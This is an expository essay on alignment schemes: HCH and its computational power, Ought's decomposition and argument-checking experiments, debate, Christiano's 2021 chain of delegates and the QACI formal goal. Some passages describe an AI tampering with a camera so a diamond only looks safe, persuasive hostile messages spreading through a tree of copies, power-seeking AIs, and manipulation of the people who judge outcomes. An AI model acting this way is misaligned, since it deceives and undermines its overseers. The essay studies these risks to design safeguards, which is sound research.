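Each class contains the ones above it. The results are lower bounds, so a scheme might be able to do more.

The proofs make the copies act out a Turing machine, with one step for each copy. Suppose the machine has to decide whether a row of 1s has an even number of them. It has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". Whenever it reads a 1, it switches state and moves right. When it reaches a blank, it stops and answers yes in the state "even" and no in the state "odd". For the row 111, the copies receive these messages, with brackets around the cell that the machine is reading:

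```
Copy 1:  even   [1] 1  1
Copy 2:  odd     1 [1] 1
Copy 3:  even    1  1 [1]
Copy 4:  odd     1  1  1 [ ]
```

Copy 1 looks up the rule, makes one change and asks copy 2 what the machine will answer from there. Copy 4 sees that the machine stops, so it replies "no". Copies 3, 2 and 1 each return the reply they received, so Alice learns that three is odd. The argument that this always works is the same as in chess. A copy answers correctly if its machine is about to stop, and every earlier copy answers correctly if the next one does.

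In weak HCH, each copy has to read and rewrite the whole tape, so the tape must stay short. But the number of steps can be enormous, because each copy performs at most one. A machine with ten states and a tape of 300 binary cells can be in about 6 × 10^93 different situations. It could go through a large share of them before stopping, with every message still fitting on a page. This is why weak HCH reaches PSPACE, which limits memory but not time. Christiano had used the same method in his account of considered judgment, where Alice advances a computation of up to a gigabyte by one step and asks the oracle how the rest turns out.

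A commenter then showed that weak HCH can do better, because nobody needs to see the whole tape. Alice can ask what is in cell 4,017 after step 90,000, whether the machine is reading that cell, and if so, what state the machine is in. The answer depends only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier, so a copy can work it out by asking three questions of the same kind. The questions end at step 0, when the tape holds only the original problem. If the machine writes its final answer in cell 1, Alice asks about cell 1 at the last step.

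A machine that runs for 10^30 steps might fill 10^30 cells, too many to fit in a message. But the number of any cell or step has at most 31 digits, so the questions stay short. The tree has 10^30 levels, each with three times as many copies as the one above, but the definition sets no limit on its size. Weak HCH can therefore solve any problem in EXP. Hubinger agreed that he had understated its power and was already writing up his own proof. Christiano's chess method points to the same result. Chess on an *n*-by-*n* board is as hard as any problem in EXP, and the copies can solve it if each question also includes a count of the moves left.

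Strong HCH removes the limit on the tape. A message now contains the machine's state, the symbol it is reading, and pointers to everything on the left and everything on the right. If the machine moves right, the copy opens the right-hand pointer and finds one symbol and another pointer. She never has to read more than this, however long the tape is. The copies can therefore carry out any program that eventually stops, so strong HCH can solve every problem in R.

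Christiano replaced the computer in his 2012 proposal with people, but strong HCH restores the ability to run large computations. Alice can send a program to the copies, who run it one step at a time, and the result reaches her immediately. She can factor a thousand-digit number or search every program up to a gigabyte in length for one that behaves like Bob. The dangers of such a search also return, and they are harder to see because a copy who changes one symbol and moves one cell to the right can't tell whether she is helping to sort a list or to run a hostile civilisation.

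Strong HCH is not a halting oracle, though. In the 2012 proposal, a program that never stopped would have hung the terminal. Here, it produces an endless chain of copies, each of whom returns the next one's reply. The definition doesn't settle the answer, because it is consistent with every copy saying "yes" and with every copy saying "no". When a commenter asked Christiano about such cases, he agreed that if the questions never end, HCH has a class of solutions and the designer has to do some work to exclude the bad ones. Alice can protect herself much as she could in the 2012 proposal. Ought suggested giving each question a budget for further questions, and a copy whose budget has run out can reply that she didn't finish.

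### Perfect people and perfect models

Hubinger's proofs assume a person who never makes mistakes and a perfectly trained model. One commenter argued that nobody can build such a model, because these schemes would solve problems outside P if training worked perfectly, and physical machines can't do that in practice. The existing safety arguments are about the perfectly trained versions, so they don't show that the systems people could build would be safe.

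He noted that this assumes PSPACE contains problems outside P, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Once weak HCH reaches EXP, he doesn't need the assumption, because EXP provably contains problems outside P.

The argument is a good reason not to rely on the proofs when training a real AI, but it doesn't affect HCH as a definition, since nobody has to build the tree. Hubinger himself thought it reasonable to treat the results as something like analogies that suggest how powerful the schemes are in theory. Another commenter said it was useful to know what would happen with perfect training, but accepted that people would need guarantees for imperfectly trained models.

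The same commenter thought P was a poor description of a human being. He could solve small logic puzzles of a type that probably lies outside P, but he couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. People run out of time and patience, which complexity classes don't measure. He also found these proofs less persuasive than the original proof for debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, because he didn't expect any of the schemes to work by simulating Turing machines.

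The need for flawless people is a problem even for the definition. If a copy makes a mistake in one step out of a million, a program of ten million steps has about one chance in 22,000 of giving the right result. Alice could give every step to three copies and take the majority answer. If their mistakes were independent, the program would then succeed more than 99.99% of the time. But exact copies given the same question make the same mistake, so she would have to vary the wording or the order of the work. Christiano compared the problem to computing with unreliable parts, which works only if the checks remove errors faster than they add them. He expected a careful person's checks to remove errors faster, though he had no proof.

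Later work on debate suggests how little a person might need to check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) considered a long computation that depends on human judgment at many points, such as drafting a contract in which every clause has to be right. In the simplest kind of protocol, one AI writes out all the steps, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and a person judges that step. They proved that, under suitable assumptions, a fixed number of human judgments is enough however long the computation gets. For a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater can win with work that grows only in proportion to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

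So a person with only an afternoon can, in theory, get a reliable answer from helpers who did far more work, as long as one helper gains by exposing the other's mistakes. HCH has no such opponent unless Alice asks some of her copies to act as one. The theorem covers only computations whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, which is far less than strong HCH can do. It also requires the debaters to write their reasoning in steps that careful people could check, and a debate can't supply those steps for moral philosophy if nobody knows what a correct one looks like.

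### Dividing a question among people with no background

HCH depends on Alice being able to break hard questions into easier ones and combine the answers. A researcher who had worked in several growing start-ups thought that people were optimistic about this because they misunderstood why bureaucracies fail. In his experience, most people in bureaucracies mean well, but clean ways of dividing up a problem are rare, and anyone who could find them reliably would make a lot of money.

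He also argued that extra labour can't make up for missing knowledge. If Alice can't tell a real expert on some subject from a fake with a good reputation, she probably can't tell who could, and her copies have the same problem. Another weak point is her wording of the top question, which only approximates what she wants to know. If it is misleading, nobody below her can find out what she meant. He said software companies constantly have this problem, even when the boss explains everything and doesn't divide the work.

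Wei Dai doubted that these lessons carry over to copies. Economists usually explain the inefficiency of large firms by conflicts of interest between their members, and copies of one person have the same values and work for nothing. But people who trust one another also struggle to share information. One participant described a group house early in the Covid pandemic whose members had spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and outdoor walks. They then agreed that each of them could do as they liked if they estimated the risk and paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. Nobody suspected anybody of cheating, but the price still prevented a lot of argument because each person could use it to work out how much their plans would harm the others.

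Another participant replied that HCH doesn't have to be efficient. Alice could devote more than 99% of the work to checking. Instead of dividing the top question herself, she could also pass it word for word to something like a scientific community, in which many teams try different approaches and criticise one another. The researcher answered that Alice would still need to know which checks to ask for. Watching the system work wouldn't show her what it had overlooked unless she already knew.

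He admitted that the same is true of anybody's own thinking, so it can't be a decisive objection to HCH alone. But the one-day limit makes the problem worse, because no copy in the tree can spend ten years becoming an expert, as Alice could in the 2012 proposal. With pointers, the copies could get around this by simulating a society whose members live for decades, and the researcher thought that copies of himself would do much better in a society than in a bureaucracy. But simulating a society would amount to the 2012 proposal with a slower computer.

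### Ought's experiments

Ought ran experiments to find out how well real people could divide up thinking. It built a web application called Mosaic, in which participants answered questions by asking further questions, and another called Relay, which let them organise the work in other ways (Ought, 2018).

From September to November 2018, people used the relay format to write computer programs. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had never seen the problem. The players solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player remembered opening a ten-page document that took the whole ten minutes to read. He did best when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One of the experiment's organizers later said that it hadn't settled much, because the difficulty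 might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

In a later experiment with a clearer measure of success, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be either true or false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations to rebut it. Each participant saw only one step of the argument, either a subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

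The researchers analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The table gives the results when participants also saw some argument, under the settings the researchers chose to accept the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of acceptances correct.

| | Quotations only | Subclaims and quotations |
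|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims that were true | 82% | 91% |
| True claims that the method accepted | 36% | 42% |
| All verdicts that were correct | 65% | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data. With two other settings, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, and between 55% and 59% of all verdicts were correct. Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time. The participants disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read, including most of the false claims. Ought also could not tell whether the extra layer of subclaims had helped.

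The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and in the quotations the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anybody who read the whole review could see that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation made this clear. In other cases, the subclaims looked convincing together but left out the one fact that mattered, and the second expert couldn't show the omission with a quotation. This is similar to the start-up researcher's complaint about missing background. Still, the participants were strangers with little training, and the arguments had at most a handful of steps, so we can't learn much from the experiment about a billion careful copies of one person.

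Others later tried the idea with language models. EleutherAI, an open research group, gave nested arithmetic problems to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Even on the simplest problems, its direct answers were right only about 15% of the time. Mistakes increased with the depth of nesting, and some of the output was unusable because the brackets no longer matched. Today's models are much better at arithmetic, but a long chain of steps still fails if one uncorrected step is wrong. Ought also published a software library for dividing tasks among calls to a language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which debaters used short quotations to persuade a judge who couldn't read the whole article. The set-up is similar to Ought's but adds an opponent who can answer back. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the results as evidence that debate works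 for this kind of task.

### Harmful messages

In his account of considered judgment, Christiano described a possible answer V that acts like a virus. Anyone who reads V writes V as their own answer, whatever question they are working on. An oracle that always returns V then satisfies the definition, because Alice consults it, reads V and writes V. He thought this extreme case was unlikely, since Alice can answer some questions without consulting anyone, and perhaps no text has this effect. But he accepted that weaker versions could spread through the network, especially if the copies search through huge numbers of answers and keep the most convincing.

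The start-up researcher described how this could happen without any malice. Far down the tree, a copy ignores her task and replies with a stirring argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. The copy above finds it convincing and passes it on. Suppose the tree has ten levels, with a billion copies on the bottom level, and one in a million of those copies does this, producing a thousand messages. Eight copies have to pass on each message before it reaches the top. If each does so half the time, about four messages will get through. With one more level, about twenty would. The messages that reach the top are the ones that readers found hardest to resist, whether or not they are true.

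As a precaution, Alice can ask another copy whether reading a reply would lead her into a mistake before she opens it. With pointers, she can have several copies examine a suspicious message in small pieces, so that nobody reads the whole thing. If she gets copies to pass on fewer than one in ten such messages, extra levels no longer increase the number that arrive. Christiano was optimistic because the tree has unlimited labour for this scrutiny. The researcher thought that copies of himself would at least watch for such messages, though he also predicted that most of them would politely refuse to take part once they saw the arrangement.

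Even if every copy behaves well and every message is honest, the whole might not do what Alice wants. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* compares the hope that good parts make a good whole with an argument by the philosopher John Searle. He imagined a man who knows only English and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, so that the room he is in appears to converse in Chinese. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because the man doesn't. Critics of Searle reply that a whole can have a property its parts lack. If so, a tree of well-meaning Alices can have aims that no Alice has. For example, by the Turing machine proof, the copies could run a hostile program while each correctly follows a harmless-looking rule.

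Alice could refuse to run any program that she doesn't understand, but she would then lose some of the computing power that the proof gave her. Christiano recognised in 2016 that, in general, a more guarded person makes the system more likely to reflect their interests but less capable. If Alice distrusted every reply, she would be safe from her copies, but HCH could do no more than Alice working alone for a day. Believing every reply would let her solve far harder problems, but only until she received a bad message.

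The 2012 definition has a milder form of the same conflict, because its Alice can take a century to decide whether to trust something. One participant in a later discussion was struck by how far Christiano had moved from that pleasant simulated environment to designs in which people handle possibly hostile messages from superintelligent AIs under time pressure. In HCH itself, the messages come from other copies of Alice, and a worried copy can pass her doubts to a thousand more. But each copy has only a day, and one of them has to decide when to stop checking. Christiano wrote that the question was whether a prudent person could be both guarded and capable, and that he didn't know the answer.

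## Christiano's 2021 version: real people in place of the hypothetical computer

In 2021 Christiano published a version in which the judges are people who could live in our future, starting with whoever owns the AI today. It uses neither the unlimited computer nor people who exist only inside a definition. The proposal takes up an appendix of *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long report written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano heads.

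The report is about training an AI to tell people facts that it uses in its predictions but that no camera shows. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond and could tamper with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. The owner wants to be able to ask the AI whether the diamond is really there.

The authors concentrate on questions like that one, which people can understand and which have clear answers. "How good would the consequences of this action be?" is far from being such a question. To answer it for the distant future, people might have to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally, and they may not yet have the concepts for that. In the appendix, the authors explain how answers to the easy questions might still be enough to define a goal for a very powerful AI. They offer this approach as an illustration, not a finished definition.

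### A chain of delegates

Alice can't say what the world should look like in a thousand years, but she can say which of two near futures she would rather live in. The AI is considering many possible actions, most of which lead to worlds containing a slightly older Alice. She asks the AI about these future selves and picks the one whose judgment she would most trust. In the paper's example, one future self comes from a world where the AI locks the door and another from a world where it doesn't. If the second has missed a meal, the first is the better choice. Alice considers only what has happened to each future self, not the long-run consequences of locking the door.

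Let H₀ be Alice today, and let

Hₙ₊₁ = the person to whom Hₙ would most like to hand over the judgment.

H₀ chooses the next delegate, H₁, in person. H₁ is still in the future, so the AI has to predict whom she would choose if she could ask the same sort of questions. This continues for a long time, until a final delegate, H_limit, is reached. The AI then takes the action it predicts H_limit would like best. Each person will usually choose a near-future version of themselves, but may choose somebody else, for example if they are about to die or know someone wiser.

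Suppose Alice owns the mining rights to a small icy moon. A company that would strip the surface offers to buy them, and the AI has to reply tonight. Probes have found something under the ice that may be alive, and Alice has no idea whether it matters. The AI considers worlds in which it sells and worlds in which it refuses. In either case Alice could be fed, rested and safe on Tuesday, so the sale hardly affects her choice of H₁. She rejects the Tuesdays on which she missed dinner or somebody broke in, and picks one of the others. Tuesday's Alice chooses a Wednesday in the same way. At one link a day, thirty years take about 11,000 links. During that time Alice studies biology and later spends three years arguing with philosophers. The last Alice has a considered opinion about whether the thing in the ice matters.

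The AI can't predict her opinion, but it may not have to. Suppose it expects her to give 0.9 to a world in which she still owns the rights, whatever she has concluded. She would give a world in which it sold them 1 if she has decided the thing doesn't matter, and 0 if she has decided it does. Selling is better only if the AI is more than 90% sure she will decide it doesn't matter. The AI isn't that sure, so it turns down the offer.

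Christiano and colleagues expect most of the AI's decisions to work like this. The AI has to keep future people safe, gather money and other resources that are useful for many purposes, and wait for instructions, none of which requires knowing much about what those people will want. They assume that keeping people safe and fairly happy is easy enough for the AI to do while competing for influence, that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to decide what is good, and that both the AI and the people can follow reasoning at least as complicated as the report's. The moon is a favourable case, because refusing the offer does Alice little harm and keeps both possibilities open. If she badly needed the company's money to defend herself, the AI would have to guess much more about her eventual opinion.

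### Why Christiano dropped the computer

Wei Dai asked Christiano what problem with the 2012 definition the new one was meant to fix. Christiano's main concern was that an AI might be able to acquire power and still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. Wei Dai had raised this concern at the time, with his example of Alice's recording hidden behind a hash. Christiano's lesser concern was that the people inside the definition might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones, because their circumstances are so unlike ours.

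Christiano built the new definition from questions that a capable AI should be able to answer easily. Some are simple predictions about human beings, and the others are predictions about the future that any AI would need if it were seeking power. Christiano and colleagues compare Alice's AI with a hostile one that gathers resources for later copies of itself, which will gather more for still later copies. Both cases involve a long chain of successors. If the hostile AI can plan along its chain, an equally capable AI should be able to reason about Alice's. If no AI can plan that far ahead, none can take the distant future away from people, so Alice's AI can safely focus on the nearer future.

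This improves on the 2012 version because a hostile AI's plans don't require it to predict what a thousand copies of Alice would write after a century in a cottage. But the comparison with a hostile AI is better evidence that the AI can reason about power than that it can reason about Alice. A hostile AI doesn't need to know what she means by "safe" or how she would like to change. The authors acknowledge that the friendly AI has to do this extra work, and hope there isn't too much of it.

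Christiano also wanted to avoid the step he had called sketchy in 2012, in which the AI treats events in a laboratory as evidence about a mathematical object. He didn't expect realistic methods of questioning an AI to produce mathematical facts far too complex for people to derive. He thought people would have to do that reasoning for the AI, so the definition might as well refer to them directly. In the 2021 version, Alice is a real person whom the AI could expect to see on camera next week.

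Christiano said that ideally nobody in the chain would be distinguishable from a real person. He didn't want anyone to reason that no AI would actually bring about a world like hers, so she must be one of the people responsible for the utility function. Alice in the 2012 version can tell as soon as her computer factors a thousand-digit number. A predicted Alice on an ordinary day has no such clue, even though most of the days the AI considers will never happen.

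The 2021 definition gives nobody a computer, but later generations can use whatever machines exist by then, and Christiano and colleagues expect them to build all kinds of tools, including other sorts of AI. Later generations can also delegate the judgment to a machine, or to a digital process that makes predictions about hypothetical people. So an Alice in 2050 could choose something very like the 2012 definition, including its unlimited computer. She would be choosing it after decades of learning how emulated people behave, whereas the designers in 2012 would have had to commit before anyone had seen an emulated person. Her AI would then still have to reason about the abstract definition. Christiano and colleagues cared more about people who would rather not delegate anything, and wanted them to be able to deliberate slowly themselves without falling behind.

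### Small mistakes and clever advertisements

Small mistakes could build up over a chain of 11,000 choices, as they could over the generations of Alice's simulated community. The authors accept this risk as essentially unavoidable, since people already decide every day what sort of person to be tomorrow and have no other way to reach good conclusions. In a later discussion, Christiano explained that he wouldn't defer directly to somebody in 2030, because he might not be able to tell whether that person's life was going well. He would ask somebody in 2029 about that person, after relying on somebody in 2028 to judge the one in 2029. He found the process a bit scary, but no worse than what people do now.

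In ordinary life, though, nobody chooses tomorrow's self from a million candidates. If Alice does, the candidate who looks best to her may have a fault she can't see. In a footnote, the report suggests that she might sometimes do better to delegate to a probability distribution over people than to a single favourite. She will need distributions anyway, because the AI can't know exactly which possible Tuesday an action will lead to. The report says that a way to combine the views of everyone in a distribution could probably be worked out, but the appendix doesn't provide one.

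Someone might also corrupt the chain deliberately. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips shows a man a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his life to making them. No single day looks wrong, and the easy questions don't expose the plot because they can't distinguish a clever plan that nobody understands from chance.

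The authors' answer relies on such manipulation being rare. Before he watches anything, the man has no strong preference among a thousand advertisements. If the AI predicts what would become of him after each one, 999 of his future selves may think a world of paperclips is bad. The AI can then discount the one who disagrees without knowing how the advertisement worked. To do this, it must consider what the marketer could have done as well as what it could do itself, and the authors weren't sure anybody could get an AI to answer such questions.

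They also found that the method gives the wrong result if most slight changes to the atmosphere would slowly drive people mad. People breathing normal air would then be the exception, and averaging would give more weight to those who had gone mad. So the AI also needs a presumption in favour of conditions like those humans are adapted to. They call the whole approach their current best guess.

The other protection is to separate the judge of a world from the people who live in it, which researchers call decoupling. If Alice's AI could raise its score by making her future self easy to please, it might do that instead of the harder work of earning money for her. Having an Alice from a different possible future do the judging removes this incentive, but the world she judges may be very strange to her. One participant in the later discussion pointed out that she might be tempted to ask only whether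 the people there seem happy, which successfully manipulated people would.

Christiano didn't expect Alice's judgments to be very hard, because each one should resemble an ordinary decision about what to do tomorrow. He imagined her approving the influences she wants in her life instead of inspecting each action for signs of manipulation. He accepted Wei Dai's frequent point that even this may be difficult. People's opinions develop through argument with others who are competing to persuade them, so it isn't easy to say which influences she should approve.

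### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai doubted that the questions would be as easy for the AI as Christiano claimed. Each person in the chain chooses a favourite successor, who may be unlikely to exist. If each person chose a successor with a one-in-ten chance of existing, the tenth delegate would have a one-in-ten-billion chance. A power-seeking AI can concentrate on likely futures, so it may never learn to predict such a person, whose world may also have unfamiliar features that make prediction even harder.

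Christiano replied that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who will exist in the world the AI brings about. He was also worried about very alien people, because the AI would find them hard to reason about, they might behave strangely, and it would have more trouble satisfying them by simple means such as asking what they want. He added that the AI reasons about all these people very abstractly and can't predict any particular thing they say.

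The reply works well when Alice picks a safe and ordinary Tuesday, because an AI that acts on her choice also makes that Tuesday likely. But the definition lets people choose whomever they trust most, so someone in the chain could prefer a successor with a redesigned brain. The reply therefore depends on people choosing conservatively.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone would get H_limit's opinion on today's decision, since she will be busy with her own life. The obvious method is to copy her, put the copy in a virtual room and explain the offer for the moon. The copy would then know that she wasn't living in the real world, which Christiano had hoped to avoid.

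He answered that, ideally, the AI would ask each person only what she wants to happen next in her own world. The last Alice, for example, tells the AI to leave the thing in the ice alone. If the AI sold the rights thirty years earlier, it can't obey, because the surface is gone. It counts that future as a failure, goes back in its planning to the night of the offer, and considers refusing instead. The AI never asks the last Alice about the sale, and she doesn't know that her instruction will help it choose between histories.

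Christiano didn't think the strong form of this could work, because people who become wiser may realise that something in their past was a mistake. If they say so, the AI will choose a different past and they will never exist, so they have a reason to hide it. Suppose the sale paid for the house where Alice raised her children. She may come to think the sale destroyed something precious and still tell the AI that she is content. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this.

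Christiano thought that some of the difficulty would affect any method that relies on people's thinking, since people might regret how they went about their early thinking. The problem is more specific to this proposal if people dislike something the AI did early on but are too selfish to want it undone.

More generally, people might look for signs that one of the possible futures is their own and always prefer it. The AI would then never have to go back and choose differently, so it would have no incentive to gather resources for them. Christiano didn't see how to restore the incentive without giving up decoupling, which protects against manipulation. He thought that many other ways of defining values had a worse version of this problem, and that the approaches that seemed to avoid it did so only by being very vague about what "values" means.

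The selfish deliberator in the 2012 version raised a similar worry, but she had less to lose because her computer could give her any life she wanted. If Alice condemns her own history, she gives up her existence and that of everyone she loves, which is a lot to ask even of a generous person.

### What Christiano and ARC have said since

The authors hoped to return to the subject in much more detail. A member of ARC's team later took the same position in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, an online discussion of the 2021 report, writing that people should decide for themselves how to reflect and when to involve AI, without having to accept whatever changes in their values a competitive race produces. The writer would be content with an AI that gave people the time and safety to do this and kept their options open. Every proposal the writer had seen for replacing the normal process of moral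 deliberation seemed "really bad".

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists most of the report's methods for questioning an AI among alternatives that ARC no longer pursues. This applies to the training methods, not to the chain of delegates. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer, speaking only for himself, discussed what an AI should be aligned to. He preferred a local form of indirect normativity to what he called the science-fiction picture of a committee of the thousand greatest minds. His AI would keep its user safe, help the user learn about the real world, and leave the hard questions to the user's future self. He thought that much of the technical difficulty lay in decoupling. He also considered the question of what to align an AI to the most neglected part of ARC's programme, and expected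 that nobody would be able to test methods for it for years.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. His post *Returning to ARC* is about explaining how neural networks produce their behaviour, so that researchers can predict when a model will misbehave and train it not to. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He doesn't discuss the delegation chain in the post, or the problems he left open in his replies to Wei Dai. In *Paul Christiano*, which introduces a November interview with him, Patel (2026) sums up the aim of alignment as a superintelligence that does what we ask, in the way we mean it.

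## QACI: chaining the answers of a real person

The people in Christiano's 2021 version live in the future, where an AI that is already acting could influence them. In 2022 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake proposed QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), which instead uses a real person's answers from before the AI starts.

In the first version of QACI, a simple program fills a large file with random data and sends it to Alice's computer as a question. Alice opens it, thinks for a day and stores an answer in another file. The AI starts pursuing its goal only after that day has ended, so it can't trick or pressure her. Its goal refers to what Alice would have stored if the file had contained a different text, such as "What should an AI aim for?" Her real answer doesn't matter, because the real question is random data. Leake later extended the interval to about a week.

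### Why the definition points to a file

Before QACI, Leake had suggested giving an AI the sole aim of running a particular program. Leake called the program an insulated goal-program because the AI would have no reason to alter it. It could contain simulated researchers who study alignment for as long as they need. Unlike the 2012 deliberation, this program would actually run, so its inhabitants would get only as much computing power as the AI could build. Leake accepted that the AI would turn everything, including the Earth, into computers, and that humanity would survive only inside the program.

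One commenter recognised this as a form of indirect normativity and pointed out that nobody had a program to run. The obvious program requires an emulated person, and powerful AI will probably arrive before anyone can make one. QACI avoids this problem because Alice sits at her own desk in the real world, so the designers don't have to scan her brain or write a virtual room for her. She also keeps her friends and her home, which removes the worry that isolation in a simulation would drive her mad.

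Leake took the idea of relying on someone who lived before the AI from Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA proposal, in which the AI searches for the agent that launched it and works out what that agent wants. Leake doubted that the mathematics would reliably pick out the intended person rather than a nearby fly or the process of evolution. A file is easier to identify. Even a 1,000-byte file has about 10^2408 possible contents, so a random one will almost certainly never occur by chance elsewhere on Earth, and Leake had several gigabytes in mind. Orthogonal, the research organisation that Leake founded, added that a string of bits depends less on physics than an object does. An AI that revises its theory of matter may no longer be able to identify a diamond, but it can still recognise the string.

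The definition now has to pick out Alice's computer within a complete description of a universe. QACI deliberately uses a pointer to do this. Christiano had counted something similar as a hazard in 2011, because the shortest model of Alice might be a whole universe with a pointer to her.

### Candidate worlds and their weights

In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Julia Persson, a colleague at Orthogonal, start from every universe that a computer could run. Each universe has a starting state, α, which includes its laws of physics, and a weight, W(α), which is larger if α is shorter to write down. A quantum Turing machine then runs the universe forward. Leake wanted a quantum machine because an ordinary one might need exponentially more steps to run a universe like ours.

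The state at step *n* gets a weight proportional to 1/*n*², so later states get less. At the earlier estimate of 4 × 10^97 steps for a universe like ours, today's state gets a weight of roughly 10^(−195). A simpler rule might have used 1/2ⁿ, but today's weight would then have more than 10^97 zeros after the decimal point, and almost any other explanation of Alice's file would outweigh the one that places it in today's state.

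In a dialogue between characters from the anime *Evangelion*, Leake admitted that *n*^1.01 or *n*^37 would also give a finite total and that 2 is just a simple number that works. A commenter found this too arbitrary. The exponent affects the result because it determines how much an early civilisation outweighs a late one, and some early civilisations may be hostile.

### Finding a file in a world

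A state of the world, ω, is a long string of bits with no labels, and Alice's file is somewhere in it as a pattern of charges on a chip. To find the file, the definition considers pairs of programs. Program *f* splits ω into the file *b* and everything else, called τ. Program *g* puts them back together. If *g* receives a different file *b*′ with the same τ, it returns a world in which *b*′ is on Alice's disk:

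γ(*b*′) = *g*(*b*′, τ).

The rule γ is a "location". It counts only if *f* can read back every possible new file, so that *f*(γ(*b*′)) = (*b*′, τ). Leake and Persson then give it the weight

L(γ) = the sum of K(*f*, *g*) × δ(ω) × S ÷ R over all pairs *f*, *g* that produce γ,

averaged over every possible *b*′. K(*f*, *g*) is larger for simpler pairs of programs. δ(ω) is the weight of the state ω in the period being searched. S measures how much of its past the altered world shares with the original, and R is the number of steps that *f* and *g* take to run.

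Simplicity matters because *f* could otherwise read any stretch of memory in any universe and apply a fixed correction that turns the contents into Alice's file. The correction would be as long as the file, so K would make the weight of such a program negligible. Describing one laptop on one planet should take far fewer bits than the correction.

S keeps the substitution small, so changing the file shouldn't also change Alice's childhood. If a quantum device produced the random data, the altered world might be another branch in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where the device produced a different file and everything before it was the same.

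For each pair of programs, the definition uses only the matching states with the highest δ. Leake and Persson intend this to select the states closest in time, so that nobody can take over the search by planting copies of the file later.

### Asking a new question and reading the answer

Once the definition has a location γ for the question file, it can insert any new question *q*′ and run the altered world forward. It then has to identify Alice's answer. Unless the answer is marked in some way, the definition would select whichever string is easiest to find, such as a long row of zeros.

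Alice's computer therefore signs each answer. If she writes the text π, the computer stores

Sign(π, *q*′) = H(π, *q*′) followed by π,

where H is a cryptographic hash of the answer and the question. Leake and Persson set its length at about two billion bits. The weight of π is then the total L of all the places where its signed form appears in the future of the altered world.

The signature has a clear purpose, although one commenter couldn't see any, but it places demanding requirements on H. Alice's computer must be able to calculate H, while the AI must be unable to do so by any method. Calculating H must also take more computation than the programs *f* and *g* are allowed. Leake and Persson suggest that H could require a quantum computer and that the AI could run on ordinary hardware. No one has shown that such a function exists.

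### From answers to a score for each action

The opening question is a text such as "return a good scoring of actions". Alice answers in a formal mathematical language, and an evaluator, E, interprets her expression. The result should be a function *u* that gives every possible action a number between 0 and 1. E discards text that doesn't describe such a function.

The central formula combines all of this. If Leake and Persson's method of combining opinions is a plain average, the score of an action *a* is

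Score(*a*) = the sum of W(α) × K(ξ) × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × N(*u*) × *u*(*a*)

over every combination of α, ξ, three locations and *u*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | Something the AI could output, such as a command for a Linux computer |
| α, W(α) | The starting state of a candidate universe, and its weight |
| ξ, K(ξ) | Information that all the searches share, such as how a laptop stores data, and its simplicity |
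| L₁ | The weight of a location for a first observation file, made before the question |
| L₂ | The weight of a location for the question file |
| L₃ | The weight of a location for a second observation file, made after the question but before the AI starts |
| *u* | A scoring function that Alice might return |
| N(*u*) | The share of her usable answers that evaluate to *u* in that universe, at that location |
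| *u*(*a*) | The score that *u* gives to the action |

The observation files help single out our world. They might contain the AI's code, an explanation of QACI, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. The sum includes only cases where the second observation comes after the question.

The AI only has to output one action with a high score and then stop. Leake expected that action to build and start a better AI. The formula takes no input, so each action's score is fixed, like the number U in the 2012 definition. Alice's final answer only has to rate outputs, not describe a good world.

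### Where the computing power comes from

Alice has a week, an ordinary computer and whatever else she can find in that time. If the computer runs a trillion steps a second, it can complete about 6 × 10^17 steps in the week. But she can save her work in her answer and have it inserted as the next question. Leake noted that the answer could be a script that unpacks a large piece of software, so each new Alice begins with the tools earlier ones built. A long enough chain can finish a program no matter how many steps it takes, provided its working memory fits in the answer.

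In 2022 Leake also suggested a "supercalculator" that would run programs requiring vast computing power for Alice and return the results. It would work only in the imagined intervals, since the real Alice could not have such a machine.

The formal version does this without an extra machine. Alice's answer is a mathematical expression, and E gives its value regardless of the time or other resources a calculation would need. The expression can include her answer to another question, and that question can contain the result of something she couldn't compute. One of Leake's examples uses Halts(program, input), which is true if the program eventually stops. Alice therefore effectively has a halting oracle, which one participant had wanted to add to the 2012 definition. If her expression has no value, E can move on to the next usable answer.

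The candidate universes don't have this power. Leake considered adding halting oracles to them but saw no need, because ordinary computation is enough to explain what we observe.

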